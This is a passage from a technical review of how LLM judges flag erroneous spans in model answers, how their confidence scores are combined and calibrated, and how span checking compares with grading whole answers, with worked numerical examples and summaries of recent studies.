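A committee requires five calls to fairly large models, plus the training. It takes fewer calls than the 12 repeated runs and draws on more than one model's knowledge, so it is usually the better choice if several good judges are available.

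### Direct scores and lists of faults

A program can derive a confidence score even if the judge doesn't output a number. Goh and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, score structured outputs, in which a model fills in named fields such as the date and total of an invoice. A field is like a span whose boundaries are fixed in advance, so it only has to be scored.

The CONSTRUCT system makes five calls at the same time. One call rates the output as a whole. Two calls score every field directly, the first with a number from 0 to 100 and the second with one of the five verbal levels. Each of the other two returns a list of the fields that seem wrong, incomplete or unreliable, followed by a rating of the whole output. A field gets 0.1 if it is on the list and 0.9 if it isn't. A field's final score is the average of its two direct scores and its two list scores.

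Applied to the penicillin answer, with the date of the discovery and the prizewinners as fields, the scores might look like this:

| Field | Number | Verbal level | First list | Second list | Average | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the discovery | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Prizewinners | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

A single list gives every field on it the same score, 0.1, so it can't rank them. When two lists disagree about a field, the field gets a middle value, as the prizewinners do. The flags from an ordinary span-marking call form such a list, so a program could combine them with direct scores in the same way.

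Goh and Mueller didn't compare the two kinds of score directly, but they did remove each call in turn. Removing a direct call lowered the system's AUROC by 3.2% or 3.6%, depending on which call was removed, while removing a list call lowered it by 3.8% or 5.7%. The lists therefore contributed at least as much as the direct scores, although the list calls also rate the whole output, so part of the effect may come from those ratings. Adding more calls improved the result by less than 1%.

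### Scoring flags together or one at a time

Once the judge has marked an answer, a program can request all the scores in one call or make a separate call for each flag. Goh and Mueller compared these options for scoring fields, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and outputs from five models. Separate calls consistently detected incorrect fields better than a single call did. They suggest that a judge scoring everything at once has to divide its attention and may give too little to the fields that need it.

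Making a separate call for each span becomes expensive for long outputs. One company that tried this on documents with more than 50 fields hit its provider's usage limits. CONSTRUCT outperformed separate calls with five calls in total, but it also used more careful prompts, so the result doesn't show that joint scoring itself is better.

Goren and colleagues scored all the claims from an answer in one call. The judge had to write one to three sentences of reasoning about each claim before scoring it, which at least forced it to consider every claim. They suggest that scoring related claims together may also keep the scores on a common scale. In a joint call, the judge can also notice that two flags describe the same mistake. Separate calls are practical for an answer with three flags and probably more accurate. For a report with sixty flags, scoring them in small, related groups seems a reasonable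 compromise.

### Scoring in the marking call or in a new one

Asking for the score in the same call that marks the spans, as Ehsan and colleagues do, takes the least compute. However, the judge then writes the score after it has quoted the words, named the fault and explained why they are wrong, and all of that text supports a high score.

A new call can also prompt the model to argue against the flag. Goren and colleagues scored answers in a new session with the same model that wrote them, but didn't test whether this helped. None of these studies compared the two options for flags that a judge had raised itself. The new call must also include the evidence again, so it may cost nearly as much as the original marking when the source is long.

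The program can include the reason for the flag in the second call or leave it out. Leaving it out makes the second opinion more independent and works well for the date, which the judge can check from scratch. It works badly for the Nobel clause, because the clause is true and the judge can't tell that it was flagged for omitting winners. For omissions and misleading passages, the prompt therefore needs to include the reason, and it can ask the judge to argue against that reason.

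### Leaving the cutoff to the program

Instead of asking for scores, a prompt could tell the judge to return only the flags it is at least 80% sure of. Wang and colleagues give a good reason to avoid this. They told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost a stated penalty, and declining to answer scored 0. Answering is worthwhile only if

confidence ≥ penalty ÷ (1 + penalty)

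With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. Even with penalties as high as 100, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

A program that applied the formula to the stated numbers did much better. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. These models were answering questions, but a judge marking errors may be just as bad at applying a cutoff to its own flags. It is safer to have the judge report every suspected error with a score and let a program filter them. Ehsan and colleagues' prompt, for example, tells the judge to mark doubtful words with the lowest confidence level instead of leaving them out.

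The same formula can set the cutoff for flags. If a false alarm does three times as much harm as a correct flag does good, the program should keep flags that score at least 0.75. The date flagged in 9 of 12 runs scores exactly 0.75, so the program would keep it. But the formula depends on accurate scores. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was so high that, even with the program's help, it scored below the 0 it would have got by declining every question.

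## Calibrating the scores

Few judges give scores that are accurate enough for the cutoff formula. A warning in the prompt can reduce overconfidence, and a program can correct the scores afterwards using flags that people have checked.

The formal definition of calibration, which Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give in *CALIBER* for whole answers, carries over directly to flags. A judge is calibrated if, for every score s,

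P(real error | score = s) = s

### A worked case with 200 flags

Suppose people have checked 200 flags from one judge:

| Judge's score | Flags | Real errors | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If a false alarm does three times as much harm as a correct flag does good, the earlier cutoff of 0.75 applies, and a program would keep the 100 flags scored 0.9. The 70 correct flags add 70 points and the 30 false alarms subtract 90, so the program would have done better to discard all 100.

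A reliability diagram plots a judge's score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of real errors on the vertical axis, so a calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's three points all lie below the diagonal, which means it is overconfident, most of all at a score of 0.9.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of flags in each group:

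ECE = sum over groups of (flags in group ÷ all flags) × |observed share − average score|

For the 200 flags, this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15.

The Brier score compares each flag's score with what the check found, counting a real error as 1 and a false alarm as 0:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A real error scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and a false alarm scored 0.9 adds 0.81. The total for the 200 flags is 50, so the Brier score is 0.25. By this measure, the judge's scores are no better than giving every flag a score of 0.5, which would also yield 0.25.

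Suppose a program replaces 0.9 with 0.7, 0.7 with 0.6, and 0.5 with 0.4. The ECE on these flags falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.225. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.62. The remaining 0.225 comes from the judge's limited ability to tell real errors from false alarms, which no remapping can improve.

#### Why ECE needs company

A low ECE doesn't prove that the scores are useful, because a constant score can achieve it, as Finlay and colleagues point out. Of the 200 flags, 61% are real errors, so scoring every flag 0.61 would give an ECE of 0. The Brier score would be 0.238, slightly worse than the 0.225 of the remapped scores, because a constant score doesn't use the judge's limited information about which flags are real errors.

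ECE also depends on how the scores are grouped. When scores take many values, they have to be sorted into bins, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose half the flags in a bin score 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half score 0.7 and are right 90% of the time. The average score and the share of correct flags are both 0.8, so the gap is zero even though the judge gave higher scores to the less accurate half.

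Small samples have the opposite effect. With groups the size of these three, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.05, because the observed shares vary by chance. In the worked case, only the gap at 0.9 is clearly larger than chance variation. The 40 flags scored 0.5 are consistent with a true rate from 26% to 55%, so the 0.5 score may need no correction.

### Three ways to remap the scores

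#### Platt scaling

Platt scaling passes every score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. One common version works with the log-odds of the score:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × L + b)), where L = log[score ÷ (1 − score)]

A program chooses the a and b that make the checked outcomes most probable. For the 200 flags, a is about 0.51 and b about −0.22, which turns scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.71, 0.55 and 0.44. An a below 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5, and a negative b lowers them all. The program has to cap the scores first, for example at 0.99, because a score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds.

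Temperature scaling is a simpler version of this method that fixes b at 0. It can't change the scores of the flags at 0.5, because their log-odds are 0 and remain 0 when multiplied by any a.

#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of an error. It uses the observed shares wherever they rise with the score, so it gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 here. Where the share falls as the score rises, it merges the groups and gives them their pooled share. For example, if 27 of the 60 flags scored 0.7 had been real errors (45%), and 20 of the 40 scored 0.5 (50%), both groups would get 47 out of 100, or 0.47. Merging creates ties in the ranking but never reverses it.

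#### Binning

Binning sorts the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the observed share of incorrect spans in its range. With one bin for each score, it also gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 here. It suits judges that state only a few round numbers. Unlike isotonic regression, it can reverse the order of two bins if the higher one happens to contain a larger share of false alarms.

#### How many labels they need

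| Method | New scores for 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 | Checked flags needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.71, 0.55, 0.44 | 100–200 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 1,000 if the scores take many values |
| Binning | 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 100 per bin for a margin of ±0.10, or 400 for ±0.05 |

The figures for binning follow from ordinary sampling error, while those for the other two are rules of thumb. Platt scaling needs the fewest labels because every flag helps fit the same curve. With the 200 flags, its margins of error are about ±0.09, ±0.08 and ±0.13 for the three scores, compared with ±0.09, ±0.12 and ±0.15 for binning. This advantage depends on the curve having roughly the right shape. Platt scaling is the sensible default with a few hundred checked flags.

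Whichever method a program uses, it must test the new scores on flags it didn't use to calibrate them. Replacing each score with its observed share always brings the ECE to 0 on the flags that supplied the shares, so that result is no evidence that the scores will be calibrated on the next batch.

### What is different about spans

#### Missed errors have no score

A judge that marks spans scores only the spans it flags, so calibration doesn't measure how many errors it misses. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors, and a judge flags 10 of them, scores each 1.0 and raises no false alarms. Its ECE and Brier score are both a perfect 0, even though it missed 90 errors. Calibration figures for such judges therefore need to be reported with recall.

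Detectors that score every character avoid this gap, but their average error can look small because most of the text is clean. Ehsan and colleagues counted how many of their five judges flagged each of about 761,000 characters, and for 83% of the characters the count was zero. If the score is the share of judges who flagged a character, their counts imply that it differs from the share of annotators who did so by an average of only 0.05 over all characters. Over the characters that at least two judges flagged, the average difference is 0.20. An editor sees only the flagged text, so the larger figure is the relevant one.

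#### Flags in one answer are related

Errors cluster in a minority of answers. In the data that Ehsan and colleagues used, the 10% of answers with the most errors contained more than half of all the characters in incorrect spans. The judge's mistakes cluster too. For example, if a retrieved page gives the wrong year for the discovery of penicillin, the judge may wrongly flag every date that depends on it.

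Related flags carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 200 flags come from 50 answers, four from each, and outcomes within an answer have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, they are equivalent to 200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 105, independent flags. The label counts in the table should roughly double in this case.

All the flags from one answer should go in the same set, either fitting or testing. Otherwise the program can fit the calibration curve to one flag and test it on another that repeats the same mistake. To estimate the uncertainty in the Brier score, the program should repeatedly resample whole answers, with all their flags, and recalculate the score each time.

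Sometimes even the answer is too small a unit for splitting and resampling data. Kulakov and colleagues worked with answers about images, and kept all answers about the same image on one side of the split. They also resampled these groups, rather than individual answers, to calculate confidence intervals. For English, they made their tuning decisions on 202 answers and scored another 157 only once. Correlation with the annotators was 0.453 on the first set and 0.423 on the second. Part of that drop may be chance, but some loss is normal when a system is tested on data that wasn't used to tune it.

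#### The overlap rule decides what is correct

When a program labels flags by comparing them with human reference marks, the measured calibration depends on how it counts partial matches. Suppose 100 flags are each scored 0.9, and 90 of them touch a human mark, 70 overlap one by more than half, and 40 match one exactly. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 if any contact counts as a match, 0.2 if the overlap must exceed half, and 0.5 if the match must be exact.

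If the score is supposed to give the chance that the flagged text contains a real error, the better test is to show people each flag with the evidence and ask them whether it is right. Exact matching is the wrong test for this purpose. Human review also counts a flag as correct when it marks a real error that the original annotators missed.

#### One curve may not fit every fault

A remapping that uses only the score gives all flags with the same original score the same new one. Of the 100 flags scored 0.9 in the worked case, 60 might concern dates and numbers, with 54 real errors, and 40 might concern omissions, with 16 real errors. The remapped score of 0.7 is correct on average, but it is too low for dates and numbers, where the actual rate is 0.9, and too high for omissions, where it is 0.4. Fitting a separate curve for each type of fault solves this but multiplies the number of labels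 needed. Omissions are probably the first type to give a separate curve, because they are much harder to judge.

### When the error rate changes

Scores that were well calibrated last month can be far too high after a better model starts writing the answers. Consider a detector that catches 75% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones:

| | 20% of claims false | 4% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
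| False claims per 1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 150 | 30 |
| False alarms | 40 | 48 |
| Share of flags that are right | 79% | 38% |

The detector works exactly as well as before, but there are fewer errors to find and slightly more true claims for it to flag by mistake. A score of 0.79 on every flag would be calibrated in the first column and more than twice what it should be in the second.

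Real error rates can vary far more than this. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The models answered 93% of questions about common misconceptions wrong, but only about 2.5% of school science questions, a 37-fold difference. These rates are for whole answers from weak models, so they overstate a current model's error rates. Even so, a calibration curve fitted on either of these two sets would be badly wrong on the other.

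If only the error rate has changed, a program can correct the scores without new labels:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

When the base rate falls from 20% to 4%, the base-rate odds fall from 0.25 to 0.042, a factor of 6, so the odds for each flag must also be divided by 6. A flag with a score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 0.67, giving a new score of 0.40. A flag with a score of 0.95 falls to 0.76.

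The program still needs the new error rate. It can estimate this from the share of claims flagged, if the detector still flags 75% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. In the second column the detector flags 78 claims in 1,000, and (0.078 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) gives 0.04. But a stronger model's mistakes may also be subtler, and the detector may then catch fewer than 75% of them. People should therefore check a random sample of new claims, including some the detector didn't flag.

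### The chance of an error or the share of annotators

A confidence score can predict two different things: the chance that a span is false, or the share of annotators who would mark it. These invented figures show how far the two can diverge:

| Span | Chance that it is false | Share who would mark it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date that few people would notice | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| A correct place name that the annotators can't verify | 0.02 | 0.67 |
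| "received the Nobel Prize for it in 1945" | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Ehsan and colleagues found cases in which a model correctly identified where a photograph was taken, but annotators marked the location because it was not explicit in the picture.

For factual claims, the chance of an error is usually a more useful target than the share of readers who would object. The labels should then come from people who have the evidence and enough time to settle disagreements. For omissions and misleading passages, there may be no fact to settle, so it is reasonable to predict the share of readers who would object. The score of 0.40 on the Nobel clause makes sense only as a prediction of that share.

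Predicting the share of readers who would object to a passage requires several annotators per answer. Three annotators give only a rough estimate. If half of all readers would object, the three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Training on many passages can average out this noise if the labels are the observed shares and aren't rounded to yes or no.

Finlay and colleagues draw a similar distinction for models that answer questions. Their models give one confidence figure before reasoning, trained to match the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and another after answering, trained to match whether that particular answer was right. On a set of maths problems, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best single-figure method. The main lesson for spans is to decide what the score means before collecting the labels.

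### What correlation cannot detect

SHROOM-Visions, the 2026 competition on answers about images, asked systems to predict the share of annotators who marked a span as incorrect. It drew 27 teams and 623 submissions. The test set included 400 answers per language that people wrote with deliberate errors. The training data had no such answers, so teams had reason to expect their scores to shift.

The competition's organisers, Vázquez and colleagues, measured confidence using Spearman correlation, as in the 2025 competition. They calculated it over the characters of each answer and averaged the results. Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, instead call the measure Pearson correlation, and Kulakov and colleagues describe it as confidence calibration.

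Spearman correlation can't show whether scores are calibrated, because it uses only their ranking. Pearson correlation also depends on their spacing, but multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. Here are two judges for the penicillin answer, one of which gives scores ten times too low:

| Words | Share of annotators | Accurate judge | Judge ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
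| in | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 1929 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| turn it into a usable drug | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| all other words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both judges get a perfect 1 on Spearman and Pearson correlation, and a perfect IoU because the 2026 rule counts every character with a probability above 0 as marked. But the low scores are off by 0.62 on average over the marked words, and a program that acts only on flags scored above 0.5 would skip all the low-scored ones.

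The same thing happens with real judges, though to a lesser degree. Ehsan and colleagues also measured the average absolute difference between predicted and actual shares. On invented content, a Gemma 4 judge with six examples in its prompt had the highest correlation of the five judges (0.338) but also the largest average difference (0.498). A fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 had almost the same correlation (0.335) and an average difference of 0.332. Choosing between these two by correlation would mean picking the one with much less accurate predictions. Combining all five judges reduced the average difference to 0.309.

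#### SpanCalib-VLM

Abebe and Moslem built their system to improve the confidence scores. A generative model, fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B, proposes the spans. A token detector, which they call a tagger, takes the answer and the image as input and predicts the share of annotators who marked each token. They train the tagger with squared error, the same penalty as in the Brier score. This is a sound way to train for calibration because squared error is smallest on average when the prediction equals the expected share.

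The system then combines the two parts:

final score = 0.55 × tagger's probability + 0.45 if the character is in a proposed span

On the English validation answers, the correlation was 0.369 for the tagger alone, 0.285 for the generative model and 0.413 for the combination. Without the squared-error training, the combination's correlation was 0.318. On the official English test, the combination had a correlation of 0.321, and its IoU fell to 0.255 from 0.391 in validation. Abebe and Moslem had chosen the weights and cutoffs on the validation answers, which probably explains some of the drop.

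These correlations show that the combination ranks characters better, but its formula distorts any calibration the tagger may have learned. Suppose the tagger correctly predicts 0.33 for a character that one in three annotators would mark. The final score is 0.63 if the character is in a proposed span and 0.18 if it isn't. No character in a proposed span can score below 0.45, although most faulty characters in this competition were marked by only one of three annotators. Fitting a calibration curve to the final scores would be an easy fix.

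#### SKstars

Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, describe a plainer failure. They used two models, a prompted Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version with 7 billion. On 50 development answers, their overlap with the human marks was almost the same (0.513 and 0.509). Their confidence scores were completely different:

| Source | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
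|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' spans in the training data | 71.2% | 20.7% | 8.1% |
| 72B model | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 7B model | 93.9% | 5.3% | 0.8% |

The average share for the annotators' spans is 0.46. The large model's average score is nearly 1, which would be more than twice the correct value even if every flag matched a human mark. The small model's average of 0.36 may be about right, although Athar and colleagues say its scores are too low. If roughly a fifth of its flags matched no human mark, the true average would also be 0.36. Its problem is that nearly every flag has the same score, so the scores can't rank the flags.

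The team kept the large model's spans and scored each one 0.67 if the small model had flagged overlapping text, or 0.33 if it hadn't. They then adjusted the scores so that their frequencies came closer to those in the training data. The resulting scores had an official correlation of 0.364, which ranked 18th in English.

Matching the frequencies doesn't calibrate individual flags. If a program assigned the three scores at random in the right proportions, the flags scored 1.0 would have an average share of only 0.46, the same as those scored 0.33. Athar and colleagues recognise this and recommend learning the scores from separate labelled examples, using features such as agreement between models and span length.

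### Calibration of claims and sentences

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest recent comparison of scores for parts of long answers. Its scores estimate the chance that a claim or sentence is correct, so the chance of an error is 1 minus the score. They measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer, not the confidence of a judge with evidence.

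Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, answered 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about science and geography. Each model wrote ten additional answers to every prompt. The main method, claim-response entailment, splits the original answer into claims, and a small model estimates how likely each of the ten additional answers is to imply each claim. The claim's score is the average of these ten estimates. If the claim that Fleming discovered penicillin appears in all ten answers, it scores close to 1.

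Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels by comparing each claim or sentence with a Wikipedia article. The table gives the range over the ten combinations of model and question set:

| Unit | Source of the score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agreement with ten other answers | 0.67–0.79 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Claim | Stated confidence | 0.58–0.69 | 0.06–0.28 |
| Claim | PageRank | 0.66–0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
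| Sentence | Agreement with ten other answers | 0.56–0.72 | 0.13–0.22 |
| Sentence | Stated confidence | 0.53–0.67 | 0.26–0.49 |
| Sentence | Same answer when asked again | 0.56–0.64 | 0.09–0.20 |

PageRank scores rank claims fairly well but are far too low to use as probabilities. The method links claims to the answers that imply them and scores each claim by how often a random walk through the network lands on it. The scores add up to 1 over the whole network, which typically has around 80 claims and answers, so the average is close to 0.01. Read as probabilities, they would mean that almost every claim is false. About 72% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims in the biographies were true, so the ECE was 0.71. Recalibration could remove most of that error.

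The opposite case is the sentence method in the last row, in which a model turns each sentence into questions, answers them several times, and checks whether the answers are identical. This method had the lowest ECE for sentences in eight of the ten combinations, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.64. Choosing a method by ECE alone would therefore give well-calibrated scores that barely separate correct sentences from incorrect ones.

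Even the main method's confidence scores need correction. On the science and geography questions, its Brier scores for claims were 0.22–0.24. Giving every claim the model's average accuracy as its confidence would score about 0.19–0.22, which is as good or better for all five models. The method can distinguish true claims from false ones to some extent (AUROC 0.67–0.72), but its poor calibration outweighs that advantage in the Brier score.

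#### The effect of the unit

The models got 65–79% of their claims right but only 35–58% of their sentences, partly because one false detail makes a whole sentence wrong. The models' stated confidence seems to have barely dropped to match. For the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell from 0.72 for claims to 0.46 for sentences, while the ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.45. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the average stated confidence was about 0.93 for claims and 0.91 for sentences. A program therefore can't fit a calibration curve on claims and apply it to sentences, even when both come from the same answers.

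Sentence labels are also less reliable than claim labels. When GPT-4o regraded samples of 400, its grades matched 89–92% of the claim labels but only 82–85% of the sentence labels. Wrong labels limit how well calibrated any score can appear. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a group of claims that are 95% true will appear to be only 86% true.

#### Using the ranking without the values

Some uses don't need calibrated scores. Bouchard and colleagues removed a fixed percentage of the claims with the lowest scores, which depends only on how the scores rank the claims. Removing the lower half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90, but it also removed many true claims.

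A fixed cutoff is less robust. Using answers from Llama 4, the researchers chose the cutoff with the best F1 on one question set and applied it to the other. F1 fell by at most 0.028 for claims and 0.049 for sentences. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a cutoff would perform after a large change in the error rate, since 69% of the model's claims were true in one set and 73% in the other.

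Changing the scoring method was much riskier. When the entailment method used a sentence cutoff from a method based on the similarity of repeated answers, F1 fell from 0.625 to 0.403 on the biographies and from 0.699 to 0.392 on the other questions. The same is likely to happen when a company replaces its judge with a newer model or rewrites the prompt, because the new scores will have a different distribution. Even if the new judge is better, its scores need a new calibration curve.

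## How span checking differs from grading the whole answer

A judge that grades the whole answer returns one verdict or score on whether the answer is good enough. For the penicillin answer, it might return 2 out of 5 instead of the three flags.

| | Span checking | One grade |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Which words are wrong, and how likely is each flag to be right? | Is the answer acceptable, or how good is it from 1 to 5? |
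| Labels needed for testing | Every faulty span, with agreed boundaries | One verdict per answer |
| Calls to a model | One for direct marking, or one per claim | One |
| Information lost | Whether the answer as a whole meets the user's need | Where the errors are, how many there are and what kind |

Span marks can be converted into yes-or-no labels for whole answers, but the spans can't be recovered from those labels. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, converted the human marks in *RAGTruth* by counting an answer as faulty if it had at least one marked span. Span marks can therefore test both judges that find spans and judges that grade the whole answer. They also give a model more precise feedback in training, but they take more of the annotators' time.

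Grading the whole answer is also cheap. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave 9,852 verdicts for about $31, or a third of a cent each. Grading and direct marking each take one call per answer, though marking produces a longer output. Checking 20 claims separately takes 20 calls.

A grade loses even more information if it combines different outcomes, as accuracy does when it counts wrong answers and declined questions alike. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Accuracy slightly favours the older model, o4-mini, which answered 24% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and declined to answer the other 52%.

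### Why flags don't add up to a grade

The number of flagged spans can't be used as a grade for the whole answer, because errors differ in how serious they are and how much they matter to the question. The penicillin answer has two false spans. An answer that was correct except for two misspelled names would also have two, but it would help the user far more.

A program could weight each flag:

penalty = sum over flags of (confidence × severity × relevance)

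Suppose severity is 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, and relevance is 1 if the question asks about the matter and 0.2 otherwise. The user asked who discovered penicillin, when, and how it became a medicine. The date adds 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95, the credit for the drug adds 0.85 × 5 × 1 = 4.25, and the Nobel clause adds 0.40 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total is 5.28, mostly from the credit for the drug.

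If the user had asked only for the date of the discovery, the same rule would reduce the penalty to 1.88, even though the answer would be wrong about the only thing the user wanted. A workable rule must therefore also fail any answer whose central point is false. These weights are choices about what users need, so they can't come from the spans themselves. A whole-answer judge makes the same choices, but usually without writing them down.

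### From span probabilities to the answer

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with a 3% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and this holds however the errors are related. The chance that the answer contains at least one error does depend on how they are related. If they are independent, it is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ = 0.46

If we don't assume that errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is between 3%, the chance that the most doubtful claim is wrong, and 60%, the sum of the chances for all the claims.

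| How the errors occur | Chance of at least one | Average number in a faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims are wrong together or none is | 3% | 20 |
| A shared cause affects some answers | 26% | 2.3 |
| Independently | 46% | 1.3 |
| Never two in the same answer | 60% | 1 |

The second row assumes that one answer in ten relies on a bad source. Each claim has a 21% chance of being wrong in those answers and a 1% chance in the rest, so the average is still 3%. Real answers are probably closest to this case, because errors cluster. Multiplying the probabilities as if the claims were independent will then make long answers look worse than they are.

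The calculation has to include the claims that the judge didn't flag. A judge that returns only flags gives no probability for the rest of the text, so combining its scores gives only the chance that at least one flag is right. For the three penicillin flags, that chance is 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.60, or more than 0.99. With no flags, the same formula would give 0, which is too low for any judge that sometimes misses errors.

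The safest solution is to calibrate the answer's score separately. A program can first calculate the chance that an answer contains an error, assuming the flags are independent. It can then compare this with the share of checked answers that contained an error and fit a curve to the difference. This requires only one label per answer. If the program also needs to predict how serious the errors are, it can add up the expected penalties of the flags, which doesn't require assuming independence.

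### Why long answers fail more often

Under an "any error" test, an answer passes only if every claim is right, so each added claim is another chance to fail. These are the failure rates for independent errors:

| Claims in the answer | 1% of claims wrong | 3% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

A model's claims can thus become more accurate while its answers contain errors about as often, because it makes more claims per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

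The two figures are consistent under modest assumptions. Suppose the older model made 20 claims per answer and got 5% of them wrong, so that 64.2% of its answers contained an error. If the newer model made 25 claims per answer and got 3.85% of them wrong, a 23% lower error rate, then 62.5% of its answers would contain an error, a relative fall of 2.5%.

Earlier figures show the same gap between the two measures. The website Aigazine reported these from the card for GPT-5.2:

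| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If errors were independent, these rates would imply only six or seven claims per answer. ChatGPT's answers often have more, so either the errors cluster or many of the wrong claims didn't count as major errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, uses both measures on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looked for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30%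 lower on the other two.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has no rate for claims. It instead measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the particular error that a user reported. The second measure is useful because it concerns one known mistake, so a longer answer isn't penalized just for making more claims. OpenAI writes that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. (The company's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra.)

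The GPT-5.5 and Astra tests both use conversations in which older models had failed. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that this should give any new model a small advantage. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates are also much higher than in ordinary use.

### How well judges grade whole answers

Liu and colleagues' study is the largest recent test of whole-answer verdicts covered here. Its 9,852 items come from six datasets and cover five types of error. For each item, a judge read the full text and decided whether it contained one particular type of error, so an answer could be marked clean for one type even if it contained another.

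The study compared GPT-6 Sol, which generates text, with five decision models. A decision model chooses between fixed labels and returns a probability for each, without writing anything else. The most accurate on four of the five types was Perplexity's model, called pplx, which cost $0.21 for all the items. The next table shows how often it and GPT-6 Sol missed a faulty text or raised a false alarm on a clean one:

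| Type of error | Dataset | GPT-6 Sol: missed | GPT-6 Sol: false alarms | pplx: missed | pplx: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | FAVABench | 17% | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Contradicts known facts | HADTest | 28% | 12% | 41% | 6% |
| Invented or unverifiable | FAVABench | 41% | 22% | 56% | 16% |
| Invented or unverifiable | HADTest | 8% | 7% | 8% | 3% |
| Conflicts with the source | *RAGTruth* | 6% | 29% | 31% | 3% |
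| Contradicts itself | ContraDoc | 31% | 13% | 45% | 5% |
| Contradicts itself | ROSCOE | 63% | 7% | 58% | 7% |
| Breaks an instruction | IF-RewardBench | 14% | 28% | 41% | 17% |

On *RAGTruth*, the two judges, GPT-6 Sol and the Perplexity model, both have a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but GPT-6 Sol wrongly flags more clean answers and the Perplexity model misses more faulty ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were faulty, GPT-6 Sol would catch 94 of them and wrongly flag about 260 clean ones, while the Perplexity model would catch about 69 and wrongly flag about 29. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference, and a single grade for a whole answer doesn't show where the error is.

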